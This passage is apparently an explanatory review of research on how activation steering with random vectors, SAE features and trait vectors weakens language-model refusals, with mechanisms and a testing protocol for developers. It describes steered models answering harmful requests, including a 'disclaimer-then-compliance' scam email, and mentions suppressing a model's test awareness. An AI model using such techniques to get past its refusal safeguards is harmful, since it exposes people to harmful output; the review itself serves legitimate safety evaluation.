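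Without steering, neither model gave a harmful answer to plain requests. With steering, the better-defended Llama gave one and GPT-OSS gave three. With CoP, steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 52% to 70% for Llama and from 62% to 84% for GPT-OSS. These are large increases, although with 50 requests the one for Llama could be due to chance. The results are closer to Goyal and Daumé's than to those for the original Llama-3, because a test with only plain requests would have shown almost nothing wrong.

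So the only evidence here from a model released after 2024 is for a vector meant to reduce refusals. The evidence for vectors with unrelated purposes, such as JSON output, comes from older models with at most 14 billion parameters. Most of the largest commercial models are closed, so only the companies that run them could add vectors to them and do the same test.

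## Would a random vector do the same harm?

Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector may have made models answer harmful requests more often because its particular direction weakens refusal. Alternatively, adding a vector of that size in any direction may disrupt the model enough to make it refuse less.

A random vector of the same norm would help separate these explanations. If the random vector did as much damage, the harm would have little to do with JSON, and developers should worry about how strongly they steer rather than which concept they choose. If it did far less, the direction would matter, whether because of JSON itself or because of some accidental difference between the two sets of prompts.

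Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on a large scale, but they did not test a JSON vector alongside them. They used open models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories of harm, without a jailbreak. The models gave no harmful answers when they were not steered.

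### One request and thousands of vectors

The first experiment used a single request, for a bomb-making tutorial. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 SAE features on Llama-3.1-8B. A steering strength of 0.5 means the vector is half as long as the average activation at the steered layer. The models always output the most likely next token, so each vector produced one fixed answer at each strength.

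Random vectors led to some harmful answers in all three models, but the steering strength required varied by model. Falcon3-7B's rate of harmful answers peaked at 3%, at a strength of 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B's rate reached 18%, but only at a strength of 2.

The harm also depended on the layer. Korznikov and colleagues steered a third, half and two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama, random vectors did the most harm at the middle layer, layer 16, and much less later on. They take this as a sign that steering disrupts the process by which the model arrives at a refusal, which would happen mostly in the early and middle layers. A simpler possible explanation is that a vector added late passes through fewer layers, so it has less effect on any behaviour, including refusal. Measuring how steering at each layer affects some unrelated behaviour would help to decide between the two.

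Under the same conditions, steering with SAE features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than steering with random vectors. Few SAE features produced harmful answers at lower strengths, only 2 out of 1,000 (0.2%) at a strength of 0.5 and 10 out of 1,000 (1%) at 0.75.

### How large a push is 0.75?

For the experiments on all 100 requests, Korznikov and colleagues chose steering strengths of 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They based these choices on the steered models' scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Panickssery and colleagues also used. At 0.75, Llama's accuracy fell by less than 1%. At higher strengths, the models began to lose more of their general ability.

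A strength of 0.75 is a large change geometrically, even though it looks gentle by this test. Suppose an activation has length 4 and the random vector has length 3. In 4,096 dimensions the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so their sum has length of about 5 and points about 37 degrees away from the original activation. Llama's layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so the original activation reaches them at about 80% of its former strength, along with a large meaningless component. At a strength of 0.5 the angle is about 27 degrees, and at 2 it is about 63.

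The push may be even larger relative to the part of the activation that tells prompts apart. Activations for different prompts often have a lot in common. If, to take a hypothetical figure, 90% of an activation's squared length were the same for every prompt, the remaining part would have only about 32% of the total length. A vector at strength 0.75 would then be more than twice as long as that part. This is why average activation length is an imperfect measure for judging the size of the push.

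A model can take a push like this and still pass an exam partly because a random vector spreads its length over thousands of dimensions. At strength 0.75, a random vector typically moves the activation along any given direction by only about 1% of the activation's length. MMLU also only requires the model to rank a few answers. The model could keep doing that while losing some of its ability to write a long answer or to judge whether it should answer at all.

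One case suggests that steering at ordinary strength can be enough to cause harm. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a public service for steering Llama-3.1-8B with SAE features. Korznikov and colleagues used it to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity" at the service's default settings, and the model answered several harmful requests. When asked for a phishing email, it wrote one after describing it as a hypothetical example for educational purposes. They had picked this feature because it was unusually effective in their own experiments, so the case shows that default settings can cause harm but not how often they do.

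### All 100 requests

The larger experiment paired every vector with every request. The table gives the results for Llama and Qwen.

| Model and vectors | Layer | Strength | Harmful answers overall | Vectors that unlocked at least five requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | Middle (16) | 0.75 | 4.6% | 387 of 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE features | 19 | 0.75 | 4.6% | 353 of 1,000 |
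| Qwen2.5-7B, random | Middle | 0.5 | 3.8% | 313 of 1,000 |

(A vector "unlocks" a request if the model answers it harmfully with that vector and refuses without it.)

So if a developer added a random vector to Llama at this strength, the model would give harmful answers to about one in 22 requests that it used to refuse. For Llama, the rate was 13% for fraud and deception, but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. The bomb request also seems harder to jailbreak than most, since SAE features made the model answer it only 1% of the time at the same strength.

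The random vectors are very unlikely to have caused harm by landing near the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine larger than 0.05 in absolute value with a direction chosen beforehand, yet 387 in 1,000 unlocked at least five requests. The most harmful SAE features also had cosines near zero with a known refusal direction.

Korznikov and colleagues originally reported higher figures. In their September 2025 abstract, they gave a rate of 2% to 27% for random vectors and wrote that SAE features added another 2 to 4 points. They revised the paper in February 2026, and in the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they give 1% to 13% and describe the harm from SAE features as "comparable". They don't explain the change in the new abstract. The rate can exceed 13%, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 18% on the bomb request at the highest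 strength. In a separate worst-case test, random vectors also succeeded about a quarter of the time on Llama-3.1-70B, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer to steer.

### What 817 dangerous features amount to

Korznikov and colleagues report that 817 of the 1,000 SAE features unlocked at least one request, and they describe most SAE features as having dangerous capabilities. But they tried each feature on 100 requests. If every feature had the overall 4.6% chance of unlocking each request, about 991 features would unlock at least one, which is more than the 817 observed. The count of 817 is therefore mostly another way of stating the overall rate.

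The shortfall means that some features are more harmful than others. If all features were equally harmful, we would expect about nine to unlock no requests, but 183 unlocked none. The worst feature unlocked 35 requests and at least six others unlocked 25 or more, which would also almost never happen under that assumption.

No feature unlocked every request, and a feature that unlocked a request in one category, such as fraud, was often hardly more likely than average to unlock one in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that nobody could screen features by testing them on a few harmful requests. That is true of the milder features, but such a test could catch the worst ones. A random sample of 20 of these requests would almost certainly expose the feature that unlocked 35, but four times out of five it would miss a feature that unlocked only one.

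The paper gives conflicting counts of the features that unlocked at least five requests, with 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. The lower count is more plausible because random vectors with the same overall rate gave 387. The 668 may be left over from the first version. Another caption gives overall rates for Llama of 4.5% to 5.6%, but the text gives 4.6% for both kinds of vector. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but a difference of one percentage point between random vectors and SAE features is too small to rely on.

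Korznikov and colleagues also show that someone who can steer a model could turn these failures into a deliberate attack.

### Incoherent answers count as safe

Steering can make a model ramble or repeat itself, and such answers count as safe. A harmful-answer rate of 4.6% therefore doesn't mean that the model refused the other 95.4% of the time. This scoring is sensible if the aim is to count answers that could help someone do harm, but it makes the rate a poor measure of how much refusal has weakened.

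Stronger steering can lower the harmful-answer rate even as refusals fall, because more of the output becomes nonsense. For example, 1,000 vectors might produce 900 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 70 pieces of nonsense at one strength, but 200 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 790 pieces of nonsense at a higher strength. The harmful-answer rate would then fall from 3% to 1%. Something like this probably explains why Falcon's rate goes back down above 0.75, since Korznikov and colleagues report that its answers lose coherence there.

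The same scoring rule makes it harder to compare random vectors with SAE features. SAE features point in directions along which real activations vary, so steering with them may damage the model's writing less. If so, it would produce a higher harmful-answer rate simply because more of the answers make sense. Counting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately for each kind of vector would show whether this happened.

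The 94% figure for the judge has a similar limit, because people checked only answers that it had marked as harmful, and not how many harmful answers it had missed. (The check does reveal something else. It used one such answer from Llama for each of the 100 requests, so Korznikov and colleagues must have had at least one random vector per request that seemed to unlock it.)

### How much does a feature's label tell a developer?

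The features that made models comply with the most requests had harmless labels, such as "providing a list of options" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility". Across all 100 requests, SAE features did about as much harm as random vectors. On this evidence, a developer can't judge a feature's safety from its label.

The directions of SAE features may still make a modest difference, despite the equal rates in the table. Korznikov and colleagues steered with random vectors at layer 16 but with SAE features at layer 19, the layer their SAE was trained on. Random vectors do less harm later in the network, so their rate might have been below 4.6% at layer 19. That would fit the results for the bomb request, where both kinds of vector were applied at the same layer and strength and the SAE features did slightly more harm.

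The labels may also be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values throughout training. The partly random SAEs scored only modestly worse on standard tests. For example, the gap was 3% to 8% when a simple classifier had to recognise concepts from five SAE units. An SAE can therefore do well on such tests without having found the directions the model uses. The comparison didn't include Goodfire's SAE, but if some of its features are partly arbitrary, it's less surprising that they behave like random vectors.

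### Fresh noise instead of a fixed vector

Steering with a random vector still adds the same vector at every token. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested something even less structured. They added random noise at every layer and drew new noise each time the model ran, so the noise had no consistent direction and averaged to zero. This also raised the share of harmful answers in most of the models they tested, including versions of Llama and Gemma, by up to 27%.

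This supports the view that disturbance alone can weaken refusal. But for each model, Shahani and Scheutz looked for noise levels that clearly changed the results while leaving the text readable. The 27% therefore comes from a well-chosen noise level, and an arbitrary level might have much less effect.

They found no such level for Qwen2.5-7B, which switched directly from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. They suggest that an extra stage of reinforcement learning made its refusals harder to disrupt. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless got harmful answers from the same model 3.8% of the time with fixed random vectors. Adding a fixed vector at one layer may leave the text coherent where fresh noise at every layer would not, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

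Shahani and Scheutz also claim that more safety training gives no extra protection. They tested this by training a small Gemma model on maths problems and measuring its maths scores under noise, which is weak evidence about refusal. They also argue that noise leaves step-by-step reasoning largely intact. On 15 competition problems, a reasoning model solved 4 without noise and about as many at low noise levels, but only around 1 at the highest levels. Refusal may well be more fragile than other abilities, as the MMLU results also suggest, but strong enough noise damages those abilities too.

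### When the direction clearly matters

Results differ for vectors that target specific behaviours, which can make a model either less safe or safer. In one of the most extreme cases in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Qwen2.5-14B answered 42% of plain harmful requests with a self-awareness vector, up from 4% without it. Other vectors made models safer, reducing the share of harmful requests answered by up to 50 percentage points under simple jailbreak templates. Korznikov and colleagues couldn't have seen a decrease, because their models answered 0% of harmful requests before steering.

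A decrease could partly reflect incoherent answers, which the judge in that study put in a separate category. Comparing each vector with its negative gives better evidence because the two have the same length. If only the size of the disturbance mattered, both should do about the same harm. In all the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the difference between a vector and its negative varied strongly and predictably with the vector's direction. So random disturbance gives a baseline of a few percent at moderate strengths, and some directions raise harm well above that baseline while others reduce harm.

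It's still unclear whether Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector does harm only by disturbing the model, as a random vector might. It added 11 to 18 percentage points on plain requests, depending on the model, while the average random vector in Llama-3.1-8B added 4.6. The gap suggests that the JSON vector does more than disturb the model, but the two studies used different models, requests, judges and ways of setting steering strength. Averages can also mislead because individual vectors vary so much. At least seven of the 1,000 SAE features, none chosen for its effect on refusal, did more harm on JailbreakBench than the JSON vector did on its own set of requests.

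## Why can a harmless vector weaken refusal?

Xiong and colleagues built their JSON vector from examples with no harmful requests or refusals, yet steering with it made harmful answers more common. Researchers have offered three explanations for side effects like this. The vector may point partly against the direction the model uses for refusal. It may change the first few words of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Or it may make the model represent a harmful request as a harmless one.

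More than one of these explanations could be true, since making a request seem harmless should also reduce refusal and change how the response begins. But they imply different things about which vectors do harm and how to prevent it.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a direction that controls refusal in chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Researchers have since found other refusal directions, but many studies still use this one as a reference.

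A small overlap with this direction can be enough to cause harm. Let w be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let the score w·h measure how far an activation h points along it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 2, and a harmful request scores 3. A developer adds a vector v of length 12 whose cosine with w is −0.1. Then

w·(h + v) = 3 + 12 × (−0.1) = 1.8

and the model answers. Only 1% of the vector's squared length lies along w, so the other 99% could be about JSON.

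The same arithmetic may explain why steering often does more damage when combined with a jailbreak. If a jailbreak lowers the request's score from 3 to 2.1, the model still refuses, but a vector with a cosine of just −0.01 then lowers the score to 1.98.

### Nine traits in six models

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, tests this explanation most directly. The researchers steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-it and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method to make nine vectors, one for each of these traits: sycophancy, openness, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, self-awareness, a preference for immediate reward, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

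They added each vector at one layer per model, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They tested the vectors on the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both plain and inside two fixed jailbreak templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports in its abstract that steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The self-awareness vector raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 4% to 42% on plain requests, and the rate was 80% when the vector was combined with a jailbreak. The 42% may be unusually high. Li and Kasneci, who also worked on the earlier study, later tested the same trait in the same model with a different judge and found an increase of only 8 points on plain requests, even at a multiplier of 1.5.

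A vector's effect was hard to predict from the name of its trait. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made harmful answers more common, as one might expect, but those for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them less common. Incoherent answers can't explain much of that decrease, because the researchers excluded them from the rate, and in 99.8% of their result files fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent.

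The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Vectors that raised the attack success rate tended to point against the refusal direction, and vectors that lowered it tended to point along it. To measure this relationship, the researchers calculated how quickly the rate changes with the multiplier:

slope = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5) / 3

If a model gives harmful answers to 60% of requests at 1.5 and 15% at −1.5, the slope is 15 percentage points per unit. For each model, they compared the nine slopes with the nine cosines. The table gives the correlations, where −1 means that all nine points lie exactly on a falling line. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they removed the overlap.

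| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression | Average change in rate that remains without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 | 89% |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 | 81% |

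The correlations are strong, and 17 of the 18 have the expected sign. Each is calculated from only nine vectors, and the same nine traits appear in every model, so the six models aren't independent tests. But this pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

The relationship was steeper in larger models. Under prefix injection, a 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an increase in slope of about 18 points in Qwen2.5-14B and about 4 points in Llama-2. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. The difference could also be because the vectors in those models are longer relative to the activations. In the threshold example, doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling its cosine, but the regression includes only the cosine.

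The pattern also holds for harmless requests. The Qwen models refused them less often when steered with the self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, and much more often when steered with the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal.

The researchers also used knowledge tests to argue that the harm doesn't come from general damage to the model, but this evidence is uneven. Gemma scored 22% on MMLU with and without steering. Random guessing among four options would average 25%, so the test could hardly have detected any damage. Llama-2's score fell by up to 8.5 points with steering.

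### Removing the overlap

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, removing it should prevent the harm. The researchers subtracted from each vector its component along w:

v′ = v − (w·v)w

The new vector has a cosine of exactly zero with the refusal direction. Steering with it reduced the average change in the attack success rate in every model, which is evidence that the overlap causes some of the effect. But the reduction was only 11% to 25%. In Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

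The cosine predicts the harm well, yet removing the overlap helps little. Both can happen if steering vectors that point against the known refusal direction also point against another direction that affects refusal more. For example, suppose refusal depends on h₁ + 4h₂, but the researcher knows only about the first coordinate. The steering vectors (−1, −1, 3), (−2, −2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) change the refusal score by −5, −10 and 5, so the first coordinate predicts the effect perfectly. Setting it to zero still leaves changes of −4, −8 and 4, which is 80% of the effect.

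The study proposes two reasons why removing the overlap doesn't restore safety. One is that refusal has several directions, and the vector may still overlap with the others. The other is that later layers may change what remains of the vector so that it suppresses refusal, even though it has no component against refusal at the layer where the developer adds it.

Li and Kasneci repeated the removal on three traits and seven kinds of prompt. This eliminated 13% of the average increase in attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama's worst case, the attack success rate was 51% before and after the removal.

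They then used optimisation to find another direction to remove from each vector. Removing that direction brought the average attack success rate to 2.3% in Llama, close to the unsteered 1.5%, and below the unsteered rate in both Qwen models. They conclude that each vector contains a separable component that damages safety.

But removing a direction from a steering vector can also increase refusal when the vector had not weakened it. Suppose the first coordinate produces the wanted trait and the second makes refusal more likely. The vector (4, 0) has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (1, −1) gives (2, 2), which makes the model refuse more. The optimisation could find such directions because it rewards refusal beyond the unsteered level. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell to 15.7%, well below the unsteered 24.5%, so the correction must have done more than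 undo the damage from steering. It may work well without identifying what caused that damage.

The directions found for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular, so the steering vectors for these traits need similar corrections. The vectors may do harm in a similar way, or there may be one convenient way to add refusal to any of them.

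### Harm without overlap

Overlap with one direction explains the harm from random vectors less well, because it can account for that harm only if the requests are already close to the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with w is typically about 1/64 in size. At length 12, that changes the score by about 0.19, and the vector is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Lowering the request's score from 3 to 2 would take a cosine below −0.083, which about one random vector in 20 million has. If the request scored 2.1, about 30% of random vectors would lower the score enough to get the model to comply.

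Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 most harmful SAE features from their test and found an average cosine of 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The feature that unlocked 35 requests had a cosine of 0.005, and the two that unlocked 29 had cosines of −0.022 and −0.015. A vector of length 12 with a cosine of ±0.027 would change the score by only about 0.3. The researchers conclude that the features don't work by simple alignment with the refusal direction, and suggest that they interfere with nonlinear circuits instead.

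The cosines rule out a large direct overlap with this particular direction, but not an overlap with other refusal directions or one that appears only in later layers. Raw cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates. It would help to know whether the cosines of the features that caused no jailbreaks differ slightly from those of the harmful features, because if they do, overlap might still matter a little.

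The simple threshold model also has trouble explaining which requests a vector unlocks. If one score decided every refusal, a vector that lowered the score more would unlock every request that a weaker vector unlocked. Korznikov and colleagues found that features unlocking requests in the most resistant categories were only a little more likely than others to unlock requests in easier ones. This suggests that refusal of fraud requests, for instance, depends partly on different features from refusal of malware requests.

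A single score also can't explain why opposite vectors sometimes both increase harmful answers. If v lowers the score, −v should raise it. Li and Kasneci mostly saw this in the Qwen models, where positive multipliers led to more harmful answers and negative ones to fewer. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automatic attack, rose by 30 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5. On plain requests, only the positive direction increased harmful answers. At half strength, negative steering had almost no effect on most of the attacks.

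One possible reason is that any large vector dilutes the refusal signal, because Llama rescales the sum of the activation and the vector. A perpendicular vector three quarters as long as the activation leaves the signal at about 80% of its original strength. A request that scored 3 now scores 2.4, and one that scored 2.3 scores 1.84, which is below the threshold. Any vector of that length has the same effect, whatever its sign, as long as it's perpendicular to both the activation and w. Dilution would explain why random vectors and opposite vectors can both weaken refusal, and why the effect grows with steering strength, but not why vectors of the same length make the model comply with such different requests.

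### The first words of the answer

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering does its damage at the start of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Xiong and colleagues call the first factor the "refusal gate". A model will probably go on to refuse if its answer begins with "I'm sorry" and to help if it begins with "Sure". They draw on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

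Suppose 2% of a model's answers to harmful requests don't open with a refusal, and 60% of those answers are harmful. If answers that open with a refusal are never harmful, the attack success rate is 1.2%. A vector that raises the 2% to 30% would raise the attack success rate to 18%, even if it had no effect on the rest of the answer. A vector that affects only what comes after the opening could raise the rate to at most 2%.

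To look for such a change, Xiong and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q over the next token, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero if p and q are the same. If a model's chance of starting with a refusal goes from 90% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04 (using natural logarithms and treating all other openings as one). If the chance goes from 90% to 50%, it is about 0.37.

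To get harmful answers for the comparison, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 answers that a classifier judged harmful. They then fed these answers, along with harmless ones, to the unsteered and steered versions of Llama-3 and Gemma, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. With both the compliance vector and the JSON vector, the difference was largest at the first few tokens, especially on harmful answers, and then quickly levelled off.

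This shows where the predictions change most, but not why. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of the change, so a vector that made refusals more likely could produce the same spike. Even if it had no effect on refusal, the JSON vector should change the opening, because JSON starts differently from ordinary prose.

The fixed texts would make the later differences small however steering works. At the first token, an unsteered model is likely to predict a refusal. By the twentieth, its context includes nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, and both the steered and unsteered models are likely to predict that the answer continues. The spike would therefore appear whether steering acted directly on the opening words or changed how the model represented the request. A random vector would be a useful control, since it might produce a similar spike.

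Li and Kasneci's correction is better evidence that the opening of an answer matters, because it is an intervention. When they optimised it, they measured refusal only in the first four tokens, using the probabilities of tokens such as "cannot" and "sorry". The corrected vectors still made whole answers safer, including under three attacks not used in the optimisation. Restoring the opening seems to have been enough to restore most of the refusals. But the corrected vector stays active throughout the answer, so it may have changed the later tokens too.

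A steered model can also open with caution and still give a harmful answer. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the "brand identity" feature, one answer began with a statement that the model wouldn't actually write a scam email, followed by a scam email. They call this pattern "disclaimer-then-compliance". The opening wasn't quite a normal refusal, because it also promised a sample response. Still, a test that looks only for refusal words at the start could count harmful answers like this one as safe.

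### Harmful requests that look harmless

The remaining explanation concerns how the model represents the request. Xiong and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the unsteered model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it was highly accurate across the layers. The activations therefore contain the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but the model may not use that information to refuse.

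They then plotted the activations from layer 30 with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups, and they drew a straight line between them. With the compliance vector, 60.8% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the line, compared with 58.2% with the JSON vector.

These percentages are weak evidence because t-SNE is designed to keep nearby activations close together on the plot but doesn't preserve large distances or directions. A straight line on the plot therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed boundary between activations. The layout can also change with the settings, the random starting positions and the other points in the data.

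Suppose harmful prompts have a first coordinate of 1, harmless prompts have −1, and steering adds 5 to the third coordinate of every harmful prompt. The first coordinate doesn't change, so a classifier that uses it would still mark every steered prompt as harmful. On a t-SNE plot, the steered prompts would probably form a separate group, because they are far from everything else, and t-SNE could place that group on either side of the line between harmful and harmless prompts.

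Even if the prompts did move towards the harmless group at layer 30, they could have crossed the line between the groups simply because steering changed the opening of the answer. Layer 30 is near the end of the model, which must be one of the two Llamas, since they have 32 layers and Gemma-7B has only 28. By that layer, the activation at the end of a prompt must largely determine the first word of the answer, so the two groups may differ mainly in whether the model is about to refuse.

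The percentages also don't match the level of harm very closely. They are almost the same for the two vectors, although the compliance vector led to more harmful answers in all three models. It would be more informative to apply the original probe to the steered activations and report how far its score moved at each layer, with a random vector for comparison.

Earlier research on jailbreaks without steering suggested that perceived harmfulness might matter. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) studied 25 kinds of jailbreak in four open models. They had ChatGPT rewrite 352 harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping most of the words, and computed a "harmfulness vector" as the difference between a model's mean activations on the two versions. They then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with this vector during successful jailbreaks.

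In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered this measure of harmfulness, but Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the drop and how often the jailbreak worked. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that one of these models, Vicuna, could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions during effective jailbreaks, though they tested only two kinds of jailbreak. Lower perceived harmfulness may contribute to a jailbreak's success, but it doesn't seem to fully explain it.

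Ball and colleagues also computed a vector for each kind of jailbreak by subtracting activations on plain requests from activations on the same requests with the jailbreak. The vectors for different kinds mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Subtracting one kind's vector also stopped most successful jailbreaks of other kinds. On average, no more than 14% of them still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. Very different jailbreaks therefore seem to change the model's activations in partly similar ways. If the JSON vector had a sizeable cosine with these jailbreak vectors, it might weaken refusal in the same way.

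The result for random vectors means that disturbing a model can also break a jailbreak, although some of the effect came from incoherent answers. This might explain why a conciseness vector that Li and Kasneci tested on Qwen2.5-7B raised the success rate of AutoDAN by 26 points but lowered that of GCG, another automatic attack, by 21. If the vector had only weakened refusal, both attacks should have become more successful. GCG produces strings of text that can be specific to one model, so they may stop working when the model's activations change.

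### How to tell the explanations apart

Overlap with the refusal direction is especially hard to distinguish from a change in perceived harmfulness, because researchers measure both in nearly the same way. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector are both differences between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues also test whether their direction affects refusal, but a direction that represents harm could pass those tests too. For example, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights might make models refuse more because its training examples contain offensive statements, so that adding it makes any request seem more offensive.

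A better comparison would use four groups of requests: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. Comparing refused and answered harmless requests would give a refusal direction that doesn't depend on actual harm, and comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers would give a harmfulness direction that doesn't depend on refusal. Gemma-7B-it refused 18% of ordinary instructions in Xiong and colleagues' test, so examples of refused harmless requests exist. Researchers could then check whether the JSON vector changes the score on the refusal direction, the harmfulness direction, or both. They could also ask the steered model whether a request is harmful, since a model that answers yes and then complies hasn't misclassified the request as harmless.

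To test the role of the refusal direction, researchers could record the score w·h at every layer without steering. They could then add the JSON vector and reset the score to its recorded value at each later layer. This would block both the direct overlap and any overlap that later layers create. If the harm disappeared, the vector would be weakening refusal through the refusal direction. If most of the harm remained, the vector would have to act through something else, such as a second refusal direction.

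The role of the opening is easier to test. Researchers could steer a model only while it writes its first five tokens, or only from the sixth token onward. If the opening matters most, the first condition should produce nearly all of the harm and the second almost none.

Each of these experiments should include a norm-matched random vector, to separate the effects of the JSON vector from those of disturbance in general.

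## How should a steered model be tested?

A developer can find out whether a steering vector weakens refusal without knowing why. She needs tests that would detect weaker refusal, and controls that show whether the vector's direction caused it.

### The order of the tests

1. Fix the whole configuration: the vector, the layers, the tokens it applies to and the steering strength.
2. Measure the wanted effect on new prompts.
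3. Send harmful requests without a jailbreak.
4. Send harmful requests with jailbreaks from an established benchmark, and with automatic attacks.
5. Send harmless requests that sound harmful. A vector that makes the model refuse everything would do very well on steps 3 and 4.
6. Measure general ability, including longer written answers as well as exam questions.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 whenever the configuration changes.

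A developer should fix the configuration before testing. If she adjusts the strength between tests, the results won't all apply to the model she deploys. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose each method's strength once, on data set aside for that purpose, and keep it for every later test. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Panickssery and colleagues' method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 58% to 84%, while a PCA vector lowered it to 28%. Panickssery and colleagues' method also raised a related score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt also gave the model a role to play. Testing only unmodified prompts would therefore have overstated the benefit.

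Ding and colleagues pick the strength that gives the most control, then check for damage. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers instead limited damage during selection. They tried eleven groups of layers at three strengths and kept the combination with the largest effect among those that left accuracy within 5 points of the unsteered model's. A developer could add a similar limit on harmful answers.

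Testing 33 combinations and picking the best also exaggerates that combination's effect. The standard error in one of these tests was about 3 points. If all 33 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would look about 6 points better than it was. The final measurements therefore need to use prompts that weren't used to pick the combination.

Steering can look more effective than it is. When Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model mentioned tests less often, but the steering had little effect on its unspoken awareness, according to thezvi. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) describes a similar problem with vectors meant to suppress social stereotypes. They suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models they mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the overall score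 didn't show this.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and testing again whenever the vector, layers or strength change. An update to the model itself should also prompt a new test. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied vectors that come from a narrow task but cause broad misbehaviour, and found that the severity varied substantially between model families, sizes and layers.

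### What each control rules out

The unsteered model should be tested with the same requests, judge and sampling settings as the steered model, to measure how much harm there is without steering. Running this baseline twice also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

Norm-matched random vectors test whether any push of the same length would do the same harm. One random vector isn't enough, because it might happen to be unusually mild or unusually harmful. A developer who drew a mild one might blame her own vector too quickly. With many random vectors, she can calculate how unusual hers is:

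p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random vectors and k is how many of them did at least as much harm. With 19 random vectors, p can't go below 0.05. With 99, it can reach 0.01.

Luo, Liang and Xuan ran into this limit in *SteerCheck* (2026). They wanted to compare an anti-sycophancy vector with three kinds of control at the 1% level, and began with 100 control vectors of each kind. Correcting for three comparisons triples the smallest possible p to 3/101, or about 0.03, so the anti-sycophancy vector could not have passed however well it worked, and they used 320 controls of each kind instead.

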